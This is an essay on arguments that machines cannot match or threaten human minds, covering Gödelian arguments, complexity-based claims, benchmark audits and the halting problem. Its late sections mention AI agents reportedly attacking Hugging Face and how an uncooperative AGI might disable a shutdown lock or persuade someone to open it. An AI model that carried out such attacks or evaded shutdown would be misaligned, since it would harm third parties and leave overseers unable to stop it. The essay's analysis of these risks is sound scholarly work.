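Gödel's reasoning shows only that if a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the machine can prove this conditional too. The logician Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, states the underlying theorem that, for any system of the relevant kind, ordinary arithmetic is enough to prove that the system's consistency implies its Gödel sentence. So the person has no advantage over the machine unless the person can establish that the machine is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the machine cannot prove its own consistency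 unless it is inconsistent.

A person may have good reasons to believe that a simple system is consistent. But a program that modelled a whole human mind would be enormous, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it would ever contradict itself. Lucas therefore argues from the mechanist's own claim that the machine is equivalent to him. If so, and if he is consistent, the machine is consistent too. He thinks a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency, because we have to assume it in order to think at all and because informal arguments can support it.

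Having to assume something is different from knowing it. Lucas himself gives the example of naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense but turned out to be inconsistent. The informal arguments would give people an advantage only if no machine could produce them, and that is what Lucas set out to prove.

Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Lucas had established only the much weaker claim that if I am a machine, I cannot both know which machine I am and know that it is consistent. I could still be a machine. Gödel was similarly cautious in a 1951 lecture, which Feferman quotes. He concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about equations in whole numbers that are "absolutely unsolvable", meaning that no proof the human mind can conceive would settle them. Lucas needs a reason to reject the second possibility, and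 Gödel's theorem does not provide one.

### Machines that make mistakes

In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing argued that the theorems about the limits of machines apply only to machines that never make mistakes, so they do not limit how intelligent a fallible machine could be. Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent formal system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence.

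Lucas replies that someone who was inconsistent in this way would be prepared to say anything, whereas people withdraw a claim when they notice that it contradicts another. He compares our contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions and thinks a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

Comparing inconsistency to a malfunction is misleading, because a computer can follow its program perfectly and still print false statements if the program contains an unreliable rule of thumb. A machine can therefore operate consistently while its assertions contradict one another.

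Lucas is also wrong about self-correction, as a simple machine for the halting problem shows. Given any program, the machine immediately answers "runs on" and then starts to simulate the program. If the simulated program stops, the machine changes its answer to "stops". It does this at most once for each program, and its last answer is always right. No machine that has to be right the first time can give the right answer for every program. The self-correcting machine doesn't contradict the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, because a method for deciding the problem must finish and this machine may go on simulating forever. Nobody can tell in general whether its current answer is final.

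Lucas considers a related proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers for a machine that adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as provisional axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. He objects that the machine must choose its axioms either at random, which would be a poor imitation of intelligence, or by definite rules, in which case Gödel's method applies again. But Gödel's theorem applies to a consistent set of statements that a program can list. A program can list everything Rogers's machine ever asserts, but that list may contain contradictions. The statements the machine never withdraws may be consistent, but perhaps no program can list them.

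### Penrose's version

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His version is about computations. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his own paper, agrees that Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies to machines more directly. The proof that Penrose relies on, which Feferman calls a variant of Turing's, goes like this:

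1. Number all the computations that take one input. Let A be a program that tries to certify that computations never stop. Given two numbers *q* and *n*, A stops only if computation *q* never stops on input *n*. A program with this property is called sound. It may miss some cases, but it never certifies anything false.
2. Running A on the pair (*n*, *n*) is itself a computation with the single input *n*, so it has a number in the list. Call the number *k*.
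3. Computation *k* on input *k* is therefore the same process as A on the pair (*k*, *k*). If this process stopped, A would have certified that computation *k* never stops on input *k*, which would be false. Since A is sound, the process never stops.
4. So we know that computation *k* never stops on input *k*, but A can never certify it.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find out what is true. The word "knowably" is essential, because someone who doesn't know that A is sound cannot carry out step 3. In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) remarks that none of them disputed this conclusion. They could accept it and still hold that mathematicians use an algorithm, either an unsound one or a sound one that nobody can know to be sound. Penrose admits that both are logically possible but finds them implausible.

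He answers the first possibility by saying that mathematical errors are correctable. He is concerned with what mathematicians can perceive in principle, and he thinks science would collapse if this ideal were unsound. He grants that actual mathematicians fall short of the ideal and that it may seem reasonable to regard them as computational beings striving for something beyond computation, but he asks how they could then have access to it. The self-correcting machine for the halting problem shows how this can happen. It is an ordinary program, yet its final answers, taken together, make up a function that no Turing machine can compute. There is no guarantee that any particular answer is final, and mathematicians are often in the same position. For example, Alfred Kempe's faulty proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years.

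Penrose responds to the second possibility by arguing that natural selection could hardly have produced an unknowable algorithm for advanced mathematics, because our remote ancestors had no use for one. He thinks selection could have favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. But selection could equally have favoured a general capacity for reasoning that is computational and imperfect, with advanced mathematics as a by-product.

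Penrose also argues that even if a robot's finished program is too complicated for anyone to understand, people know the procedures that produced it, such as the training of neural networks. He argues that they could use these procedures to construct a formal system that covers everything the robot regards as unassailably proved, and then apply Gödel's theorem to that system. The difficulty is again whether the system is sound, because people can know exactly how they trained a neural network without knowing whether everything it regards as proved is true.

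### The argument that critics overlooked

Penrose complained that most of his critics had missed the main new argument of *Shadows of the Mind*. It is supposed to work even if we do not know which system we are:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof available to people. Call this supposition "I am F".
2. Our methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Adding the true statement "I am F" to F gives another sound system, F′.
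3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived this sentence from the supposition that I am F, by reasoning that people can follow. F′ contains all such reasoning, along with the supposition, so F′ can prove the sentence after all.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same holds for any other system in place of F.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), David Chalmers found this argument much more interesting than the first. Penrose reports that Chalmers objected to step 2 because the assumption that we know ourselves to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself. The contradiction would arise even for a mind that was not a computer, so it cannot show that the mind is not a computer.

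Penrose replies that self-trust is harmless if we restrict what a system may assert. He imagines a system that asserts all the true statements of the form "this computation never stops", and nothing else. This system can privately believe that it is always right without contradiction. However, it is not a computer, because no Turing machine can list all the true statements of this form. For a computer that reasons as in steps 1 to 4, the contradiction returns. One can conclude either that mathematicians are not computers or that they are not entitled to be certain of their own soundness. Penrose chooses the first conclusion but does not rule out the second.

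Another critic, Daryl McCullough, offered the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." Anyone else can believe it unassailably and be right, but if Penrose did, it would be false. Penrose calls this a travesty of his argument, and the two cases do differ, since Gödel's sentence is an ordinary statement about numbers. But the example illustrates how someone can be unable to assert a truth simply because it is about them, which doesn't mean their mind is weaker.

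Penrose also accepts a consequence that gives reason to doubt the argument. Suppose we give a Turing machine an oracle, an imaginary component that correctly answers every halting question. The new machine is not computational in the ordinary sense, but by the same reasoning, we are not machines of that kind either. Nor are we machines whose oracle answers halting questions about oracle machines, and so on up a very long hierarchy. Penrose infers that understanding is "something very mysterious". A simpler explanation is that the same difficulty arises for any precisely described reasoner, computational or not, that tries to establish that its own reasoning is sound.

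### New physics in the brain

If human understanding is not computable and the brain is a physical object, some physical process in the brain must be uncomputable. Known physics contains no obvious candidate, so Penrose expects a revolution in physics at least as great as the change from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's.

Penrose's proposal concerns quantum superposition, in which a system is in a combination of several possible states. He argues that a superposition becomes unstable when the states differ enough in how their mass is arranged, because each arrangement corresponds to a different shape of space-time. The superposition then collapses into one of the states. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, and that the outcome affects the strength of connections between neurons. The outcome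 of the collapse would be the uncomputable element.

Penrose described this as a tentative outline. He called his reasons for expecting the future theory to be uncomputable "far from conclusive" and conceded that it was a fundamental problem to explain how delicate quantum states could survive in microtubules and extend from one neuron to the next. Feferman also finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he considers Penrose's whole project quixotic and thinks the Gödelian argument adds nothing to the case against such a model.

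The philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that imitating a person is a finite task even if Penrose is right about the brain. Penrose replies that a table of stored answers would have to be exponentially larger than the person it imitated, and that whoever filled in the mathematical answers would need the understanding in dispute. But this does not rule out a program of reasonable size that produces the same behaviour in another way.

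### A theorem about systems that never err

Lucas and Penrose both need people to know that a machine is sound. The computer scientists Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, turn this requirement into an explicit assumption and obtain a rigorous theorem. Their paper was part of FORC 2026, a conference on the foundations of responsible computing. They consider AI systems that either answer a question or abstain, for example by outputting "don't know", and they define three properties:

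- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. If it uses randomness, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be right.
- A system is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. Their assumption may rest on proof or on testing, and it may be mistaken.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

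The theorem is that no system has all three properties.

The proof adapts the one for the halting problem. It is simplest for a system A that uses no randomness, always finishes, and has the task of judging whether programs stop. A program G runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A outputs "stops", and otherwise stops. An accurate A cannot output "stops" for G, because G would then loop forever, so G stops. People who trust A to be accurate can follow this proof and conclude that G stops, but A can never give the right answer. For systems that use randomness or may run forever, Panigrahy and Sharan use a more elaborate program that examines a record of A's workings.

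Retraining A to handle G would not help, because one could write another such program for the new version. In a finite variant of the argument, for any time limit *T*, people who trust A can give a short proof that a particular program will not stop within *T* steps. If A runs for slightly less than *T* steps, it can only answer "don't know". This problem is solvable, but A needs far more time than one would expect from the length of the human proof.

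Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the argument of Lucas and Penrose, and do not claim that human reasoning is superior to every AI system. The advantage in their proof does not depend on being human, since a second AI system that trusted A could use the same proof to show that the program G stops. Only A cannot announce this conclusion, because G is built to do the opposite of what A predicts.

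The definitions are also demanding. A system could prove every theorem mathematicians have proved and still fall short of human-level reasoning as defined, because it abstained on a single program written to defeat it. The paper acknowledges that an accurate and trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems.

In the first version of *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) called a system "safe" if it never made false claims and "AGI" if it matched people on every problem. The later version uses "accurate" and "human-level reasoning" instead. The new terms are better because the old ones suggested that safe AGI is impossible, which does not follow. A system could help someone build a weapon without ever making a false claim, or it could be harmless even if it occasionally misjudged whether a program stops.

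The main theorem does not cover systems that sometimes make mistakes. If A is such a system, it might output "stops" for G, and G would then run forever. The short proof assumes that A is accurate, so people who know that A can make mistakes can't use it. They could run A on G and observe the result, but another computer could do the same.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to some systems that make mistakes, namely those that always finish and are *calibrated*. If a calibrated system has any chance of answering "halts", that chance must be within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts, and the same goes for "does not halt". The system may therefore give the wrong answer up to a quarter of the time for a program that uses no randomness and halts. Every calibrated system always abstains on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99. However, the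 limit on errors has to hold for every program and every input, so people and current AI models, which are usually reliable but confidently wrong about a few programs, are not calibrated in this sense.

### What machines now do in mathematics

Lucas and Penrose both take their evidence from mathematics, so an uncomputable human ability should show most clearly there. Machines have recently become very good at mathematics. QbitAI (September 2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. The score is for a set of 43 problems that Epoch had corrected in June.

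In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, so the manuscripts should not be counted as 722 established theorems. Even when a proof passes the check, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims.

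None of this refutes Lucas, who expected machines to outdo human minds in nearly all respects and claimed only that each machine would have one weakness. It is a bigger problem for Penrose, who in 1996 did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could even converse as fluently and intelligently as the fictional robot in his book seemed to. He also expected that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose most computers' lack of understanding. Someone could reply that today's models get their understanding from the human writing they were trained on, but that is harder to maintain when a model proves something that no person had proved before.

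Logicians have shown, as Feferman describes, that most everyday mathematics can be carried out in relatively weak formal systems. This helps to explain why machines can do so much mathematics despite Gödel's theorem. The systems cannot prove their own Gödel sentences, which are true, but mathematicians hardly ever need those sentences. So even if people had an uncomputable ability to recognise such truths, a machine without it could do most of a mathematician's work.

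### From different to harmless

In 2012, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the idea that minds exceed Turing machines to argue against the singularity, a predicted runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. If human intelligence is beyond every Turing machine, he argued, ordinary computers can never reach it, nor can they surpass it by designing better computers. Rapaport replies that no mathematical argument for this conclusion is as generally accepted as the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable.

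Bringsjord's conclusion also would not follow from a sound version of Lucas's argument alone. A machine can fail to match people in one respect and still far exceed them in designing computers, which is the ability that the runaway process requires. More generally, a machine does not have to recognise its own Gödel sentence to do harm.

Lucas allowed that people could build a machine to imitate any particular piece of mental behaviour, but not every piece at once. An engineer could therefore try to imitate the pieces that make a person dangerous, such as deception or military planning, and leave out the recognition of Gödel sentences.

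He also considered a very complicated construction of valves and relays that began to act on its own account and could answer its Gödel question. He would no longer call it a machine, and would say that its makers had created a mind. His argument therefore excludes only artificial minds that work entirely by definite rules or by random choices among permitted steps. Penrose's physics would also allow for artificial minds, since engineers who understood an uncomputable process in the brain might be able to build a device that used it.

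## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, a physician and biochemist who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Like Lucas and Penrose, they conclude that machines will never match us, but they do not make Lucas and Penrose's claim that people can do something no program could do. They kept the core argument in the second edition (2025) and defended it in a paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

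Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, who regard the mind as the work of a physical organism. Nor do they claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew the equations and the starting conditions. They claim that nobody can obtain these. Their argument has four steps:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. To match human intelligence, a computer would need an adequate model of the system that produces it, namely a human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
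3. This system is complex, and nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, whether by writing down equations or by training a program on data.
4. So no computer will ever match human intelligence.

In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) explains that a model is adequate in their sense if its predictions are accurate enough for the task.

### Complex systems and ergodic processes

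Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. Simon gives the weather and the stock market as examples of complex systems, and lists the seven features Landgrebe and Smith ascribe to such systems. The parts and boundaries of a complex system change over time. Different kinds of parts interact in different ways. All four fundamental forces of physics act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system away from equilibrium. The line between the system and its environment keeps shifting. Small initial differences can grow into large ones. The system is also non-ergodic.

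The formal part of the 2026 paper is about the last feature. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all the histories that might have happened. If X(*t*) is the quantity of interest at time *t*, its average from time 0 to time *T* approaches the expected value E[X] as *T* grows. For example, each molecule in a bottle of water at rest eventually spends equal time in parts of the bottle of equal size, so watching one molecule for long enough gives the same averages as a snapshot of all of them. This stops being true when someone heats or shakes the bottle.

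Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble they take from Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is half of 1.5 plus half of 0.6, which is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses another ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original sum. That is a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round, since the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949. For players who start with $100, the two figures soon move apart:

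| Rounds played | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of a player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 20 | $265 | $35 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

A few extremely lucky players account for the high average, while almost everyone else heads towards zero. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge what is likely to happen to any one player.

A few lines of code can model this gamble, however, and compute both columns of the table. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurring patterns. They may be right, but then non-ergodicity alone doesn't put a process beyond mathematics. The other features of complex systems would have to do that, and the paper contains no comparable derivation for them.

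### From the gamble to machine learning

Most current AI systems get their abilities from data. In supervised learning, a training procedure adjusts a program *f* to reduce its average error on *n* examples:

(1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the right output, and ℓ measures how far the program's answer is from the right one. The programmers care about the expected error on future cases. Statistical theory lets them estimate it from examples if the examples and the future cases come from the same probability distribution. A program that has learned from ten years of records to predict electricity demand will probably do well next year if people go on using electricity as before, but it may do badly if half of them buy electric cars.

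Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the data a machine receives in use will always differ from its training data. On this view, no sample of human behaviour can be adequate, and excellent test results do not guarantee future performance.

The gamble itself is a counterexample to the first part of this inference. It is non-ergodic, but its odds never change, so a program trained on past rounds would keep estimating them correctly. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a separate premise, that human life keeps changing in ways past data do not cover. This premise is plausible enough without appealing to ergodicity.

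A more serious problem is that losing a guarantee does not prove that a program will fail. Someone who learned to drive in a quiet town has no guarantee of managing in Rome, but most people do manage, because much of what they learned still applies. A program may likewise pick up regularities that persist while others change, such as the rules of grammar or arithmetic. Statistical theory does not settle how often this happens, so one has to look at how the programs perform.

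Landgrebe and Smith's book made a testable claim of this kind, that it is impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Rapaport (2024) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that ChatGPT arguably does respond this way, although he agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that it doesn't understand its responses.

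Defenders of neural networks sometimes cite a theorem that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the theorem removes any worry about what networks can represent. They object that it doesn't show how to find the right network (whether training could do so in a feasible time is a separate dispute), that the situations people face have no fixed bounds, and that there may be no stable function from situations to intelligent responses. These are fair limits on the theorem, but they leave open whether training can find a network that is good enough.

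### Three objections to the argument from physics

The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle implies that a universal quantum computer could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith give three reasons why this doesn't refute them.

They first point out that the principle is a conjecture about physics, and that physicists have only very incomplete models of nature, which mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. But the argument from the brain doesn't depend on the full principle, since a good enough approximation of the brain would be sufficient.

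Their second, more substantial objection is that the simulation requires the brain's exact initial state and its Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for its energy, which determines how the brain changes over time. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Nobody has a model of such a system or could measure its initial state. So even if the principle is true, it gives engineers no method for building anything.

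Simon replies that copying a particular brain is different from making another system of the same type. Forecasters can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Someone hoping to live on as a computer program might need the measurements that Landgrebe and Smith describe. A company trying to build AGI only needs a system with human-level intelligence, which need not be as complex as a human being. Simon grants that nobody has yet shown such a system to be possible, but the difficulty of measuring 10²⁶ particles is no evidence that it is impossible.

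The third objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. It would reproduce one history of a non-ergodic system, and the future would remain just as hard to predict. But a human brain is not such a predictive model either. A simulation with the same abilities as the original person, including the same limited ability to forecast, would have human-level intelligence. The objection would count against a machine that had to foresee everything, which is far more than AGI requires.

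### Whether a machine needs a model of the mind

These points bear on step 2, the claim that a computer can match human intelligence only with an adequate model of the system that produces it. A chess program beats grandmasters using a model of chess and a way of searching through moves, without a model of a grandmaster's brain. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that chess, unlike human life, has fixed rules. But then the dispute is about how far such methods extend, which the complexity of the brain does not settle.

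Chalmers's argument from evolution applies here, because an unthinking process produced brains without a model of them. Training a neural network is similar in that programmers specify a procedure for adjusting the connections, and the procedure arrives at settings that nobody designed and hardly anyone understands. Landgrebe and Smith count these settings as an implicit model, and say that optimisation cannot produce an adequate model of a complex system either. Evolution shows that an intelligent system can come into being without anyone being able to describe it mathematically. It does not prove Landgrebe and Smith wrong about optimisation, since it had a vast amount of time and worked on living tissue instead of programs.

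Simon also doubts that machines can only be simple logic systems and not complex systems. During training, a network's settings keep changing. The usual training method is non-ergodic, because it often gets stuck in one region of the possible settings and never reaches the others. It can also be chaotic or nearly so. If intelligence requires complexity, some computer programs may already have a good deal of it.

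Simon asks in what sense people cope with the changing world that is supposed to defeat machines. Hardly anyone predicts stock market crashes, and our best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If coping requires adequate models of such systems, people do not cope either. If flawed approximations are enough for people, they may be enough for a machine. Rapaport makes a similar point about self-driving cars, for which Landgrebe and Smith demanded reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers have never met that standard, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement.

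Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. People can improvise, but their brains have had a great deal of preparation. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the brain, and people then spend years learning before they can, for example, calm an angry customer. Landgrebe and Smith also believe that brains are physical, so any special way that brains have of handling novelty must be a physical process. They would have to show that no program can do what this process does, and the difficulty of describing the process doesn't show that.

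### A proof or a difficulty

In the book, Landgrebe and Smith say they mean that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and they give the undecidability of the halting problem as an example of such an impossibility. Rapaport objects that they never supply a comparable proof for AGI. He distinguishes two meanings of "cannot": that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and that no such method could exist. In his view, they assert the second but support only the first. The gap is easier to see in the 2026 paper, where they describe the models as unobtainable "in practice" but still maintain that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

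They argue that no method is coming. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith thinks that finding one would take a revolution in mathematics more important than the invention of calculus. The book also cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. If mathematicians have made little progress on a problem, that is some evidence that it is hard, but only weak evidence that they will never solve it.

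Rapaport's other main reply is that a partial model may be enough. Every model leaves things out, and so does human thought. Someone who tried to take in every detail of a situation would be too overwhelmed to act. A balloonist does better with a few facts about hot air than with a description of every atom in the balloon. Rapaport is less fair when he takes "adequate" to mean "perfect", since Landgrebe and Smith ask only for predictions accurate enough for the task. They also accept that partial models exist, such as language models that mostly get syntax right. But on their own definition, a model's adequacy depends on the task, so one would have to check it for each task, and no general argument from complexity can settle it in advance.

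Rapaport compares their case to an argument that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. Even if they are right that copying the whole brain is hopeless and that statistical learning alone will fall short, they have not ruled out other methods or combinations of methods. He suggests adding explicit reasoning about common sense, or raising a machine among people like a child.

The inference from the impossibility of AGI to the safety of AI is also weak. Rapaport observes that a machine might rule the world even if it failed to understand a pun or responded badly in an emergency. Landgrebe and Smith think the real challenge is to find new jobs for people whose work machines take over. But their argument, like Lucas's, sets no limit on how good a machine could become at a particular harmful task, such as breaking into computer networks.

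### Flawed benchmarks

AI companies often support claims of progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith argue that many of these tests are unreliable. When researchers hid incorrect answer options from some commercial models, the models could guess what they were, which suggests that the test questions were in their training data. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith relate these cases to Goodhart's law, often stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

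Their most detailed example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, on which the best systems scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped using the set in February 2026, as it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some reference solutions from memory.

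Remembering a solution raises a model's score unfairly, but many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores unfairly. Only the first defect supports the claim that benchmarks exaggerate what machines can do.

Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor intended to limit memorisation, on which leading models scored roughly 23% at its release. They find the contrast with the older benchmark striking, but acknowledge that the harder tasks explain part of the gap. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

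OpenAI also judged about 30% of those tasks to be broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of software engineers found 249. Most of the faults make a task unfairly hard, for example because a hidden test requires a detail that the instructions don't mention. A smaller number make a task too easy because the tests accept incomplete solutions.

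The flaws make 80.3% an unreliable measurement, but they can't account for most of it. If 30% of the tasks were broken and the best model passed every one of them undeservedly, it would still have passed about 50 of the other 70 in every hundred, or roughly 72% of the sound tasks. Memorisation could account for some of those passes, since the tasks are public. Even so, the 23% that Landgrebe and Smith cite is a poor guide to what models could do by the time their paper appeared.

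They admit that flawed tests do not prove their thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI. An audit shows only that a particular test failed to measure what it was supposed to. In their view, the audits weaken the case for general machine intelligence but give no reason to think it impossible.

### Unfamiliar games

Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail better tests, in which the problems are new, constantly renewed and hard to optimise for. They think machines will be unable to cope with sequences absent from their training material.

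ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt at a test of this kind. It consists of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of them. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation behind the benchmark reports two scores for Astra on its semi-private set of games. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can carry over from one move to the next:

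- With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7%.
- With the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9%.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this figure with Astra's 99.9%, although the two come from different harnesses. With the same harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

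ARC Prize also counted how many actions each player needed. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra beat this baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. Its notes show that it built a working model of a game it had not met before, using its own compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned.

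The result contradicts the prediction as Landgrebe and Smith state it, unless the games resemble Astra's training material more closely than ARC Prize intended. That is possible to some extent, because other games in the benchmark are public and developers could have practised on them. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended real world. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore reply that such games are not complex systems in their sense. Their prediction would then apply only to open-ended environments, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

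## Whether unsolvable problems limit what machines can do

Landgrebe and Smith mention the halting problem only as an example of something mathematically impossible. Other people apply it to AI directly, in an argument short enough to give in full:

1. No algorithm solves the halting problem.
2. An AI system is an algorithm running on a computer.
3. So there is something that no AI system will ever be able to do.
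4. So AI is not a grave threat.

The first three statements are true or nearly true. One could object to the second that a system that learns from its users is more than a single calculation with a single answer, but even a network of ordinary computers can't solve the halting problem. The fourth statement doesn't follow from the third. Sharks are dangerous to swimmers even though they can't climb trees. The argument also needs the premise that a machine is a grave threat only if it can solve an undecidable problem.

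### The missing premise

Hardly anyone would assert that premise once it is written out. One way to test it is to replace "AI system" with "person". People can't solve the halting problem either, unless Lucas and Penrose are right, so the same argument would prove that no person is a grave threat. Even if Lucas and Penrose are right, starting a war has never required insight into Gödel sentences.

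The premise has a better defence, which is that a machine would have to predict what people and their computers will do to get the upper hand over them, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can answer such questions about every program. But the machine would only have to predict particular systems, for a limited time, and better than its opponents can. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it contains a certain kind of software flaw, yet criminals regularly find flaws because they need only one flaw in one program. OpenAI's own agents, which had only ordinary computation to work with, very likely carried out an attack on the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

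Real tasks are also finite, and a finite task is never undecidable. It may be too large to solve in practice, but people face that difficulty too. A machine can succeed without the best possible plan, just as a company can bankrupt its rivals without proving that its strategy is optimal.

In *Implication of Uncomputable Problems*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, Nathan1123 (2025) asked how far undecidable problems would limit an AGI, and whether people could exploit them to contain or shut down an uncooperative one. Nathan1123 imagined a shutdown system that the AI could disable only by solving the halting problem. A commenter, Viliam, replied that anyone who knew how to build this could probably build a system that nothing could disable.

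Such a lock also has to check whether an answer is right. If its designers already know whether the program they ask about stops, then somebody has solved that case, and the AI may be able to solve it too. If they don't know, the lock can't check the answer. An ordinary password works better. With either kind of lock, an AI that can't open it may still persuade someone to open it.

### The busy beaver

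The forum question also mentioned the busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó devised in 1962. It concerns all the Turing machines that have *n* states and use a tape on which each square is either blank or contains a 1. When started on a blank tape, some of these machines run forever and others stop. The problem is to find *S*(*n*), the number of steps taken by the machine that runs longest before it stops.

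With two states, the winner is this machine:

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | print 1, move right | B |
| A | 1 | move left | B |
| B | blank | print 1, move left | A |
| B | 1 | move right | stop |

The machine starts in state A and prints a 1, then prints another on the square to the right. It goes back over the first 1, prints a third to the left of it and a fourth to the left of that. Then it moves right, reads a 1, moves right again and stops, after six steps in total. Every other two-state machine either stops within six steps or never stops, so *S*(2) is 6.

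The values soon become unmanageably large. A machine with *n* states has a table of 2*n* lines, and each line can be filled in 4(*n* + 1) ways, which gives the numbers of machines below.

| States | Number of machines | Longest run that ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 step |
| 2 | 20,736 | 6 steps |
| 3 | about 17 million | 21 steps |
| 4 | about 26 billion | 107 steps |
| 5 | about 63 trillion | 47,176,870 steps |
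| 6 | about 232 quadrillion | unknown |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state winner in 1989. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that no other five-state machine runs longer and then stops. For six states, Pavel Kropitz found a machine in 2022 that stops after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power 10 to the power 10, and so on). Nobody could run such a machine to the end, so Kropitz had to work out mathematically what it would do.

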